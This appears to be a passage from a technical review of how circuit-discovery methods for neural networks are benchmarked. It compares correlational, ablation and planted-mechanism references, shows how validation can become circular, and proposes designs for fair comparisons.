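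Because these graphs are so small, an empty graph scores competitively. The 16 true graphs have 4, 8, 2, 3, 3, 6, 3, 2, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 edges, for a total of 53. Returning an empty graph for every network would miss all 53 edges and add no false ones, so the mean SHD would be 53/16 = 3.31. The next table compares this baseline with the three methods on the same 16 networks, with edge counts averaged over the trials and rounded.

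| Method | True edges found, of 53 | False edges | Mean SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 0 | 0 | 3.31 |
| EAP | 17 | 14 | 3.08 |
| CircuitLasso | 23 | 7 | 2.35 |
| EAP-IG | 27 | 9 | 2.19 |

EAP finds a third of the true edges but barely improves on an empty graph. Each true edge found lowers the SHD by one and each false edge raises it by one, so a method beats the empty graph only if it finds more true edges than false ones. CircuitLasso did worse than an empty graph on three networks, and EAP-IG on two.

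Missed edges accounted for 81 per cent of CircuitLasso's errors, 75 per cent of EAP-IG's and 72 per cent of EAP's. Yin and colleagues consider CircuitLasso's low number of false edges a strength, arguing that false edges usually do more harm than missed ones. But EAP-IG found half of the true edges and CircuitLasso only 43 per cent. SHD partly hides this difference because CircuitLasso's fewer false edges offset some of its missed ones.

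The Mary and John task strongly affects the overall averages. Yin and colleagues do not give its number of true edges, but the difference between the 17-task and 16-network averages implies about 16 errors each for CircuitLasso and EAP-IG, and about 12 for EAP. EAP therefore made the fewest errors on this task, which is the largest source of errors, but the most on the other 16 networks combined.

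The speed advantage may not hold for larger models either. CircuitLasso's computing time grows with the square of the number of units, because it fits a coefficient for every possible edge. Yin and colleagues prove that CircuitLasso needs less computation than EAP-IG if the prompts are long enough relative to the number of places where it records activations.

### Known circuits beside circuit faithfulness

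In an ordinary language model, researchers can measure a circuit's faithfulness but have no true graph to compare it with. A circuit that omits a backup head may preserve the output perfectly, so a good faithfulness score doesn't show that the circuit is complete. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore measure faithfulness in four language models and also test the methods on a planted network, which has six layers of four heads and performs the Mary and John task. They trained it in much the same way as Gupta and colleagues trained theirs.

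For a circuit C in a network N, they define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between the original prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves like the whole network has f = 1. They compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and report the area between f and 1, called the circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better. For the planted network, they report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where higher is better.

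The next table compares the two measures on the Mary and John task. Exact edge patching replaces the signal on each edge in turn and measures the effect on the answer. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep. Information flow routes, an observational method, connects two units if the earlier one's output closely resembles the later one's input. One version of EAP-IG blends the prompts' embeddings, and the other blends their internal activations.

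| Method | Planted network, AUROC | GPT-2 Small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
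| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Mueller and colleagues tested ten methods on these three networks, not counting random scores. The planted ranking of these methods has a Spearman correlation of −0.03 with the GPT-2 ranking and 0.65 with the Qwen ranking, while the GPT-2 and Qwen rankings have a correlation of 0.47 with each other. Changing the network can therefore alter the order of the methods as much as changing the reference from faithfulness to known edges.

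Exact edge patching causes much of the disagreement. It is the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted network, and without it the correlation between the two rankings rises to 0.35. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly there because they ran it on fewer examples, and because effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Too few examples can't be the whole explanation, since random noise should pull an AUROC towards 0.5, and edge patching scored 0.28.

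The reference may be partly at fault. In their own Mary and John network, Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of the program to a whole layer. If Mueller and colleagues did the same, the true graph could include heads that do very little, and a method that accurately measured the effects of those heads would give their edges low scores.

Information flow routes shows the opposite pattern. It does as well as one version of EAP-IG on the planted network, but on Qwen its circuits are hardly more faithful than random ones. Scoring by known edges and scoring by faithfulness can evidently rank methods differently. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict how faithful they are. Geng and colleagues also found that faithfulness misranked some pairs of circuits in InterpBench. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes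 a competition based on MIB that scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well. This result is about faithfulness and may not extend to recovering known edges.

### Are planted mechanisms too clean?

One objection to planted networks is that their mechanisms are much tidier than learned ones, and Gupta and colleagues' own results are good evidence of this. In their planted Mary and John network, swapping in a planted unit's value from another prompt changed between 48 and 100 per cent of answers, depending on the unit, while swapping a spare unit's value changed at most 0.1 per cent. In GPT-2 Small, swapping a unit in the published circuit changed only 2.8 per cent of answers on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for other units. These figures exclude the first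 MLP, which changed nearly every answer when swapped but was not examined in the original study of the circuit. A method that easily separates mechanism units from other units in the planted network could therefore fail in GPT-2.

The planted circuits are also tiny. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) annotates 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits, fewer than two per circuit on average. Each network performs a single task, while a language model uses the same units for many tasks.

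InterpBench networks are still more realistic than networks compiled with Tracr. For one program, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one MLP layer with that of an ordinarily trained network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the Tracr network. They also pruned networks with ACDC at a range of cutoffs and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five programs, the correlation with the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks was 0.80 for InterpBench and 0.57 for Tracr.

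Gupta and colleagues reply to the objection by arguing that a method which cannot find the circuit in such simple networks will not give faithful results in large ones. This is a reasonable presumption, but a method can fail on InterpBench for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. In their own tests, ACDC did about as well as EAP-IG and far better than EAP. They found very small gradients in these networks, possibly because the networks were trained to pass every intervention check. Small gradients seriously handicap EAP, which relies on the slope at a single point. On GPT-2 Small, which was not trained this way, EAP's circuits were as faithful as EAP-IG's.

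Omitting a planted edge can be correct. InterpBench includes a program that copies its input, and at least one unit in its planted circuit had no measurable effect on the output when Gupta and colleagues resampled it. The planted graph has two edges, and all three methods that Yin and colleagues tested missed one of them. If the missed edge connects to the unit that had no measurable effect, the methods described the network more accurately than the planted graph did. Researchers can check for this by intervening on each planted edge before they count its omission as an error.

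Success on planted networks is harder to extend to language models, especially for observational methods. Gupta and colleagues trained their RASP networks on randomly sampled inputs, whereas in ordinary text many words and ideas occur together. This co-occurrence is probably why CircuitLasso linked hunger to "-self" in GPT-2 Small. A regression is far less likely to produce a false link like this when a planted network is tested on random inputs.

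## Which methods each reference favours, and how validation becomes circular

A discovery method scores well when the reference measures the quantity the method estimates, even if neither matches the mechanism. This can happen even when the mechanism is known. Geng and colleagues ran the gradient method EAP-IG on ten InterpBench networks and kept circuits of the same size as the planted ones. They scored each circuit by how often it still gave the intact network's answer under resampling. On average, EAP-IG's circuits equalled the planted circuit's score on one task and beat it on the other nine, so at least some of them must differ from the planted circuit.

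The margins are small, because the planted circuits already scored between 97 and 100 per cent. The planted circuits were also at a disadvantage, since Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each planted unit, probably including some that have little effect. But EAP-IG searches for edges whose replacement changes the output, and the score measures how well the output is preserved under replacement, so a method of this kind can score higher than the correct circuit.

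### One network, three references

The seven-unit network from the worked example, which has a common cause, cancellation and redundancy, shows how much the choice of reference matters. The table gives each graph's precision against each reference, using the same cutoffs as before.

| Graph being scored | Correlational reference | Zero-ablation reference | True wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, 8 edges | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
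| Zero ablation, 3 edges | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| True wiring, 5 edges | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Correlation has a precision of 100 per cent against the correlational reference and 12.5 per cent against the ablation reference. Ablation has a precision of 100 per cent against the ablation reference and 33 per cent against the correlational one. A researcher could therefore make either method score higher by choosing the reference.

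A method that returned the true wiring would have a precision of only 60 per cent against either reference, and in each case would score lower than the method that uses the same statistic as the reference. Ablation has an advantage here because all its edges are true. But each method finds only three of the five true edges, and ablation's perfect score against its own reference does not reflect the two it misses.

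### How a correct graph loses to correlation

Regression and other methods that hold units fixed have a particular disadvantage under a correlational reference. Suppose that A, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables that carry different parts of the input, and that

B = A + N₁, C = B + N₂

The true edges are A→B and B→C. Spearman's coefficient is 0.69 for A and B, 0.80 for B and C, and 0.56 for A and C, so a correlational reference with a cutoff of 0.5 also has an edge from A to C.

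A regression of C on A and B gives B a coefficient of 1 and A a coefficient of 0. It correctly leaves out the indirect link from A to C, but this omission lowers its recall against the correlational reference to two out of three. Pairwise correlation wrongly keeps the link and has perfect precision and recall against the same reference.

An ablation reference can have the same effect. Setting A to zero changes C by 0.46 standard deviations on average, so a graph of total effects also includes A→C. Regression would score perfectly only against a reference that measures direct effects, such as one built by path patching.

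### What to expect from each family of methods

The entries in the next table are expectations based on what each family estimates, not measured results. They assume that the ablation reference records how later units respond when the experimenter ablates one unit at a time.

| Method family | Correlational reference | Ablation reference | Planted mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise correlation | Near-perfect: it computes the same coefficients | Low precision: units with a common cause correlate without influencing each other | Low precision for the same reason, though it can find redundant edges |
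| Regression, PC, NOTEARS, DAGMA | Worse than correlation: they rightly drop indirect links and common causes | Mixed: they find direct effects but omit the indirect ones in the reference | Good if the units vary separately and the graph omits no parent |
| Comparing feature directions | Good where a layer passes a feature on unchanged, poor elsewhere | Good where the effect runs straight through the residual stream | Poor for anything that attention or an MLP computes |
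| Ablating single units | Low recall: a common cause produces no ablation effect | Near-perfect with the same prompts and replacement value | Good for edges without backups, but it adds indirect edges |
| Gradient estimates of ablation | Low recall, as for ablation | Good where units respond almost linearly, poor where they saturate | Good unless the gradients vanish |
| Pruning by effect on the output, as in ACDC | Low recall: it drops units that do not affect the output | Misses responses that never reach the output | Good if the planting also used effects on the output |

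Some of these expectations have been tested. For the ablation reference, Guo and colleagues used several rules to choose sets of up to ten SAE features per task, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. They measured effects on the output, not on other units. For every combination of model and task, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Their average lead over the probe-coefficient sets ranged from 0.31 to 2.14 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability across models. Their lead over sets chosen by FDFI, the feature-importance statistic, was less consistent, and in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average.

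This is the right test for someone who intends to ablate or steer the features, but it favoured the gradient over the other rules because the gradient is the first-order estimate of an intervention's effect. If Guo and colleagues had judged the sets by how strongly their features correlate with the answer, correlation would almost certainly have come out best.

*When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026) tests discovery methods on synthetic gene networks, where the true graph is known. With clean data, Pearson correlation was less accurate than every method that fits a causal structure. The study recommends it only when dropout is heavy, meaning that many active genes wrongly appear as zero. NOTEARS had the highest average AUPRC, 0.912, in the experiments with linear equations, but the simulated data suited it because it also fits linear equations. The advice about dropout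 may not apply to SAE features, because their zeros are real values and not measurement errors.

The usual comparisons on neural networks with planted mechanisms leave out observational methods. Gupta and colleagues tested five techniques on InterpBench, and all five choose units or edges by the measured or estimated effect of interventions on the output. The training losses used to plant the mechanisms measure the same kind of effect. The results of CircuitLasso, an observational method, are therefore more impressive on these networks than they would be on a neutral reference, although an empty graph does nearly as well on many of them.

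### Shared statistics and shared data

Validation is circular when the test partly repeats the procedure that produced the graph. In the clearest case, a researcher draws edges using Spearman's coefficient and checks them against a reference built from the same coefficient, which shows only that the computation is repeatable. Using Pearson correlation or mutual information for either the graph or the reference makes the circularity less obvious but does not remove it, because a common cause raises all three measures.

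Using the same data twice is a separate problem that can arise even with different statistics. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) estimates a graph with a standard algorithm, GES, and then estimates the graph's effect sizes from the same dataset. Noise could be mistaken for an effect even when the true graph had no edges. A similar but milder problem occurred when the true graph was sparse and random.

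The reason is selection. There are 2,016 pairs among 64 unrelated units. If the activations are normally distributed, the largest correlation between any two units over 300 observations will be about 0.2. A researcher who picks that pair and measures it again on the same observations will get the same 0.2, but the expected correlation on new observations is zero.

Ablation can also make validation circular when the method and the reference use the same prompts. In a deterministic network, repeating an ablation on the same prompts gives exactly the same numbers, so an edge that exists only because of something unusual in those prompts will appear in both the method's graph and the reference.

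### Shared replacement values

Two ablation graphs can agree because they use the same replacement value. In the worked network, mean ablation finds all five true edges, while zero ablation misses the redundant pair. If the reference graph comes from zero ablation, the mean-ablation graph has a precision of 60 per cent, because the two edges that zero ablation missed count as errors. The less complete zero-ablation graph gets 100 per cent.

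The misranking rates that Geng and colleagues report have the same weakness, because their test of which circuit is better uses resampling. This is true even for InterpBench, where the mechanisms are known. Across all four discovery methods, faithfulness misranked 8.7 per cent of pairs of circuits on InterpBench with resampling, 12.0 per cent with mean ablation and 28.9 per cent with zero ablation, but the order could change if the test used zero ablation.

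The choice of which edges to keep can affect a circuit's score as much as the replacement value does. Makou and colleagues evaluated circuits at the edge level, keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected, and at the source level, keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher at the source level. At that level, a circuit with one edge from every component would count as the whole network and get a perfect score. Source-level evaluation therefore favours methods that spread their edges over many components, even if most of the edges are wrong.

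### Candidates chosen by one method

Researchers often ablate only the pairs already selected by a method that needs less compute. The results are real ablation effects, but the reference cannot contain any edge that the selection missed.

Suppose a network has 1,000 true edges, and a correlational screen returns 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are true. If ablation then tests each candidate without error, the reference contains those 300 edges. The screen's recall against this reference is 100 per cent, although its real recall is 30 per cent. Another method finds 600 of the true edges, 150 of them among the candidates. Its real recall is 60 per cent, but its recall against this reference is only 50 per cent. The other 450 true edges it found are counted as false, or ignored if the comparison is restricted to the candidates.

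Droste and colleagues' test of Gemma-3-4B had this weakness. Balcells and colleagues sampled more evenly when they checked their similarity measures in GPT-2 Small. They drew feature pairs from different ranges of similarity, such as ten pairs with a Pearson correlation between 0.1 and 0.2, and ablated the earlier feature in each pair. The average effect rose with every similarity measure, though least clearly with Jaccard similarity.

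The sample included weakly similar pairs, so the measures could have failed this test. But it contained equal numbers of pairs from each similarity range, while the great majority of pairs in the network have low similarity. The result therefore does not show what share of true edges a cutoff would miss.

### Interventions inside a fitted model

Validation is most circular when a researcher fits equations to recorded activations, sets a variable to zero in those equations, and treats the resulting change as evidence about the network. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) evaluates its graphs this way.

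They used 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. For every question, they averaged the activations of layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium over the tokens, and they trained an SAE on these averages with 256 features, of which 13 are active at once. They then fitted a linear model to the 64 most frequently active features:

C ≈ CW

Each row of C holds the feature activations for one question, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge from feature i to feature j. The fit penalises large weights and cycles. The paper calls the method DAGMA-style, but the cycle penalty it gives is from NOTEARS. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 edges.

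To evaluate a graph, Meherab and colleagues compute a Causal Fidelity Score:

1. Pick 20 features with many outgoing edges, and pair each with a random feature.
2. Set feature i to zero in C, recompute CW, and average the absolute change over the features that i points to with a weight above 0.01. Call this average Δᵢ.
3. In each pair, divide the chosen feature's Δ by the random feature's Δ, using 0.001 as the smallest divisor and 10 as the largest ratio.
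4. Average the 20 ratios.

A score of 1 should mean that the chosen features do no better than random ones. The graphs scored 5.654 on average, compared with 1.032 for randomly chosen features. Features with the most variable activations scored 3.382, and those with the strongest activations scored 2.479.

Step 2 never reruns GPT-2. Because CW is linear, setting feature i to zero changes the predicted value of feature j by exactly −cᵢWᵢⱼ, where cᵢ is the activation of i. For a feature with outgoing edges, therefore,

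Δᵢ = (total activation of i) × (mean weight of its outgoing edges)

Both factors are known once the fit is finished. The score would be just as high if every edge came from a common cause.

A real ablation would probably contradict the graph. All 64 features come from the same layer, like the "appeals" and "affirmed" features of Song and colleagues, so removing one cannot influence another through the network's computation. Re-encoding the altered activations with the SAE might still change some values, but all of these edges are false by the ablation reference.

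The choice of targets adds to the circularity, because the same graph supplies both the targets and their effects. Δ is an average over a feature's outgoing edges, so having many edges does not automatically raise it, but having none makes it zero. Dividing by 0.001 instead of zero then usually produces the maximum ratio of 10. Meherab and colleagues report that many ratios reached 10 because random features often had no outgoing edges. If 52 per cent of pairs had a ratio of 10 and the chosen features had no advantage in the rest, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.68, about what they found.

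They conclude that the reported score is a lower bound, since the cap can only reduce a ratio. But they also suggest a cleaner version, drawing random features only from those with outgoing edges. That would remove the pairs with an artificial divisor, so the score could fall.

The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If a quarter of features had no outgoing edges, about 19 per cent of random pairs would divide the effect of a feature with outgoing edges by the effect of a feature without any. If each of those ratios were 10, those pairs alone would bring the average to about 1.9. The reported average is 1.032 for all three benchmarks, with the same standard deviation, although their graphs differ. Either features without outgoing edges were rare, or the baseline came from a different calculation.

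The other two baselines do better than random because choosing strong or highly variable features tends to raise Δ, which includes a feature's total activation. These baselines choose features without using the graph, whereas the graph-based choice is evaluated with the same weights that produced it.

The score shows that features with many outgoing edges are prominent in the fitted equations. This held across 15 runs, five for each benchmark, so it is unlikely to be the result of one random start. These features could be sensible candidates to ablate in GPT-2 itself. The p-values, below 0.0001, are for the difference between the scores and do not make the edges more likely to be causal.

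Meherab and colleagues concede that their equations are linear, that the features come from one layer of one model, and that the baselines are lightweight adaptations. Their ROME baseline, named after a method for locating and editing facts, ranks features by variance instead of running ROME's original procedure. They also advise treating the graphs as partial evidence. They do not list as limitations that they never intervened on GPT-2 or that they used the same 300 questions for fitting and scoring.

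Zeroing a variable in a fitted model can be a fair test if the outcome depends on something outside the fit. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender was a misleading clue. They used CircuitLasso to rank SAE features from Pythia-70M, picked the gender-related ones by hand, and set them to zero. The classifier was 90.5 per cent accurate on balanced test biographies, compared with 61.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier trained on the same biased data. The fit could not have guaranteed this result, so it supports the choice of features, though not the edges between them.

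### Both references on one network

A non-exhaustive search found no studies that score several discovery methods against both a correlational and an ablation reference on the same network. Much of the software needed for such a study already exists. For instance, *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers thirteen discovery algorithms in a common workflow, with six diagnostics and matched baselines.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) come closest in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*. They studied GPT-2 Small on a name-completion task, treating the residual stream at one layer and token as a unit. They inserted each unit's value from the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt and recorded how far the correct name's score recovered. They ranked pairs of units by how strongly these recoveries correlated across prompts and, separately, by partial correlation, then tested 50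 pairs from each ranking on separate prompts. The table compares these with random pairs and with pairs that ranked low on correlation.

| Pairs tested | Mean influence on the later unit | Statistically significant, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation | 0.373 | 50 |
| Highest partial correlation | 0.305 | 45 |
| Random | 0.122 | 29 |
| Low correlation | 0.102 | 33 |

The separate prompts rule out shared data, and the random pairs provide a comparison that many such tests lack. But more than half of the random pairs had a significant influence, so it is less remarkable that all of the most correlated pairs did. Some influence is also inevitable with these units, because the residual stream at one layer feeds directly into the next. The correlations are between the effects of interventions, not between undisturbed activations, so the study does not test a correlational reference in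 the usual sense.

A further measurement reversed the order of the four groups. It was the amount that restoring the earlier unit adds to the output once the later unit has been restored, and it averaged 0.018, 0.053, 0.073 and 0.112 from the top row to the bottom. The values varied so widely within groups that this order may be due to chance. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri call the quantity mediation, but a low value does not count against an edge, because restoring the earlier unit as well adds nothing if it acts only through the later one.

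They leave a full comparison of correlational graphs with paired interventions to later work. With 120 units, testing every pair would take 7,140 runs per prompt.

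## Designing a comparison that does not decide its own result

Researchers can avoid favouring one method by making most decisions before they run any method. They have to decide first what the graph should show, because the choice of reference depends on it.

### What the graph should show

Joshi and colleagues recommend first stating the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. Researchers should also state which interventions would measure it and which explanations would fit the evidence equally well. For a causal graph, the estimand is usually one of four quantities.

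| Quantity | Reference | Assumptions behind the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Rank correlation on undisturbed runs | The recorded inputs represent those of interest |
| Total effect | Ablation, with all later units free to respond | The ablation changes only the chosen unit, and the replacement value is reasonable |
| Direct effect | Path patching | The same, and the units held fixed cover every indirect route |
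| Mechanism | A planted graph, or effects that persist under many single and joint ablations | The network really uses the planted computation, or no untested backup hides an edge |

Papers seldom set out such assumptions. Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) examined ten papers, including those that introduced ACDC and path patching. None had a section listing the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five supported a causal claim with a validation score, such as circuit faithfulness, without saying what else would have to be true for the claim to follow.

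One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had not chosen at random. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. The audit of ten papers is therefore the better evidence, although it is too small to show how common the omission is.

Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions and, for each one, report a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against it. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. But in a comparison of discovery methods, a researcher whose reference relies on the assumption that backups hide few edges would have to run some joint ablations to check it.

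### Candidates, data and edge budget

The next step is to fix the units and the candidate pairs without using any of the methods under test. For example, a researcher could take 1,000 SAE features from an earlier layer and 1,000 from a later one, chosen only by how often they fire. Every method then has to rank or select from the same million candidate pairs.

Every method should also receive the layer order. *FoundCause* (2026) includes a simple correlation baseline, whose edges have no direction. The paper's structural Hamming distance counts an edge predicted in both directions as an error even where the true graph has an edge. Without the layer order, correlation would be penalized for missing edge directions that anyone can read from the architecture.

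The methods also need the same prompts, including any altered versions. A method that intervenes during its search gets information that an observational method lacks, so the researcher should either cap the number of interventions or report it beside the score.

Both graphs need the same edge budget because a difference in size alone can make them look different. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the Greater-Than task. One combination of settings gave a circuit of size 10, and another gave one of size 28. Their Jaccard index, the fraction of edges in either circuit that appear in both, was 0.086. If the sizes are edge counts, the circuits shared three edges, and the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

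### Building the reference

The researcher should build the reference on prompts that no method has used in its search. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured every gradient and intervention on another 1,755.

The search prompts and the reference prompts should normally have the same mix of templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. If the search prompts used one template and the reference prompts another, a method could find the right graph for its own prompts and still score badly. New templates are better kept for a separate test of how far the graphs generalise.

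The replacement value can change which edges appear, so the reference needs several replacement values, including one that no method used in its search. If the methods all use resampling, for example, the researcher could add mean ablation and a partial replacement that moves each unit halfway to its value on another prompt. The researcher should separately report any edge that appears under only one value. The toolkit in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports zero and mean ablation side by side for this reason.

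Finding redundant edges requires some joint ablations. *AtP* describes a method for choosing them that adds each unit to a group with probability p, ablates the whole group, and repeats with new groups. A unit's estimated effect is the average result for groups that include it minus the average for groups that do not. This method is efficient because every run contributes to the estimate for every unit.

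*AtP* assumes that effects roughly add up and treats interactions as a small bias, but this bias is useful for finding redundancy. Suppose a later unit's activation falls by D only when two redundant units are both ablated. Ablating either one alone has no effect. When random groups of units are ablated together, each of the two has an estimated effect of pD, because the other is ablated in a share p of the groups. A larger p makes redundancy easier to detect but also disrupts the network more.

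The researcher should then run the same methods, with the same settings, on a network with a planted mechanism. InterpBench provides such networks, but a fairer test would also include planted backups, which ablation handles badly, and inputs that tend to occur together, which correlation handles badly.

Relying on a single agreed reference can mislead a whole field. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery. Of those that used real data, 35 per cent relied solely on one dataset of 11 proteins and related molecules in immune cells. The graph treated as correct for this dataset is disputed and varies between studies. The dataset includes interventions, but fewer than 5 per cent of the studies using it tested whether a method could predict the interventions' effects. A comparison on neural networks can include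 that test by using each method to predict the effects of ablations on the reference prompts.

### Scores and baselines

If a score needs a cutoff, the researcher should choose it before seeing the results. Scoring each method's whole ranking of edges, for instance with AUPRC, requires no cutoff for the methods, but the reference still needs one to define its edges. Comparing the rankings with the sizes of the ablation effects requires no cutoff for either.

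The scores also need baselines, such as the empty graph, which did nearly as well as some methods on InterpBench. The empty graph's precision is zero divided by zero, so the researcher must choose a convention. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) sets it to 1 only if the true graph is empty too.

Another baseline is a random graph. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, took a true graph with eight of the ten possible edges between five variables and drew 1,000 random graphs with seven edges each. Ignoring direction, their median precision was 0.86 and their median recall 0.75. Petersen gives the values to expect from guessing:

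expected precision = m_true / m_max, expected recall = m_est / m_max

Here m_true is the number of true edges, m_est is the number of edges the method returns, and m_max is the number of candidate edges. With a million candidates, 10,000 true edges and 10,000 random guesses, about 100 guesses will be right, give or take 20. A method that returned 10,000 edges and got 150 right would be clearly better than chance, but its precision would be only 1.5 per cent.

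*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) reports how often a random graph with the same number of edges does at least as well as its method. In a neural network, this baseline is too easy to beat if a few features have most of the edges. Suppose that 1,000 of a million possible edges are true, and that they all run from 100 of the earlier features to 100 of the later ones. A method that identifies these 200 features but pairs them at random has a precision of 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a uniform random graph, even though its output doesn't show which feature influences which. A random graph that keeps each feature's number of incoming and outgoing edges would do about as well as this method, so it is the better baseline.

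### Uncertainty over prompts and autoencoders

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They also resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and reran the whole discovery procedure on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from different samples had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

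A researcher comparing two methods should resample the prompts repeatedly and recompute the difference between the methods' scores each time. A hard sample may lower both scores, so the difference often varies less between samples than either score does.

The result may also depend on the SAEs, which supply the nodes, and resampling prompts does not show how much. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and others in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The researcher therefore has to repeat the whole comparison, including the reference, with several SAEs and check whether the same method does best each time.

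### Four kinds of pair

An overall score hides the cases where correlation and ablation disagree. To study them, the researcher can sort the candidate pairs into four cells.

| Correlation | Ablation effect | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A real influence, possibly an indirect one | Path patching |
| High | Low | A common cause or redundancy | Remove likely backups, then ablate the earlier unit |
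| Low | High | Cancellation, an effect at another token position, or an artefact of the replacement value | Other replacement values and positions |
| Low | Low | No influence, or one that both measures miss | Joint ablation of a random sample |

In the seven-unit network from the worked example, the high-correlation, low-effect cell contains both the false edge b→c and the true edge g₁→f. Neither measure can tell them apart, but joint ablation can.

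Each method should then get a separate score in each cell. A method that scores well only where correlation and ablation agree adds little to either. A method that finds g₁→f and rejects b→c has recovered something we could not learn from correlation or ablation alone.

### What the reference costs

With 1,000 earlier features and 1,000 later features, a complete single-ablation reference covers a million pairs. On 200 prompts, it takes only 200,000 ablated runs and 200 clean ones, because each ablated run shows the effect on every later feature. Using three replacement values instead of one raises the number of ablated runs to 600,000.

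Sampling can reduce this a great deal, but only if the researcher samples earlier features instead of pairs. A random sample of 2,000 pairs would involve about 865 different earlier features, and each would need its own runs.

| Design, with 200 prompts | Pairs covered | Ablated runs |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier features, one replacement value | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| All earlier features, three values | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
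| 2,000 random pairs, one value | 2,000 | About 173,000 |
| 100 random earlier features, one value | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 random earlier features, three values | 100,000 | 60,000 |

The researcher can sort the 100,000 pairs from the last design into the four cells and draw 200 from each for joint ablation. Each of these 800 pairs needs two runs per prompt, one with the likely backups ablated and one with both the backups and the earlier feature ablated. With 25 prompts, that adds 40,000 runs, bringing the total to 100,000 runs. If effects vary across prompts as much as Méloux and colleagues found, the standard error is about 10 per cent of a typical effect with 25 prompts, compared with 3.5 per cent with 200.

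Because the cells differ so much in size, the researcher has to weight each tested pair by the number of pairs in its cell divided by 200. The next table uses invented numbers. "Confirmed" means that the joint ablations showed an influence, and the last two columns give the share of confirmed edges that two imaginary methods, P and Q, found.

| Cell | Pairs | Confirmed, of 200 | Estimated edges | Found by P | Found by Q |
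|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High correlation, high effect | 600 | 180 | 540 | 95% | 95% |
| High correlation, low effect | 2,400 | 50 | 600 | 90% | 10% |
| Low correlation, high effect | 400 | 150 | 300 | 10% | 90% |
| Low correlation, low effect | 96,600 | 2 | 966 | 0% | 0% |

Without weights, Q has a recall of 81 per cent and P has 60 per cent. With weights, Q has 35 per cent and P has 45 per cent. The ranking reverses because the cell where P does better represents twice as many edges as the cell where Q does better.

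The weighted figures are also much less certain than they look. Two confirmed pairs in one cell account for 966 of the 2,406 estimated edges, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for that cell runs from about 120 to 3,400. Testing 2,000 pairs there and confirming 20 would narrow the interval to about 600 to 1,500, but would take another 90,000 runs. The sample included one earlier feature in ten, so the researcher multiplies by ten to estimate totals for all million pairs. Pairs with the same earlier feature are not independent, so any resampling should draw whole earlier features rather than individual pairs.

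### Interventions on which the graphs disagree

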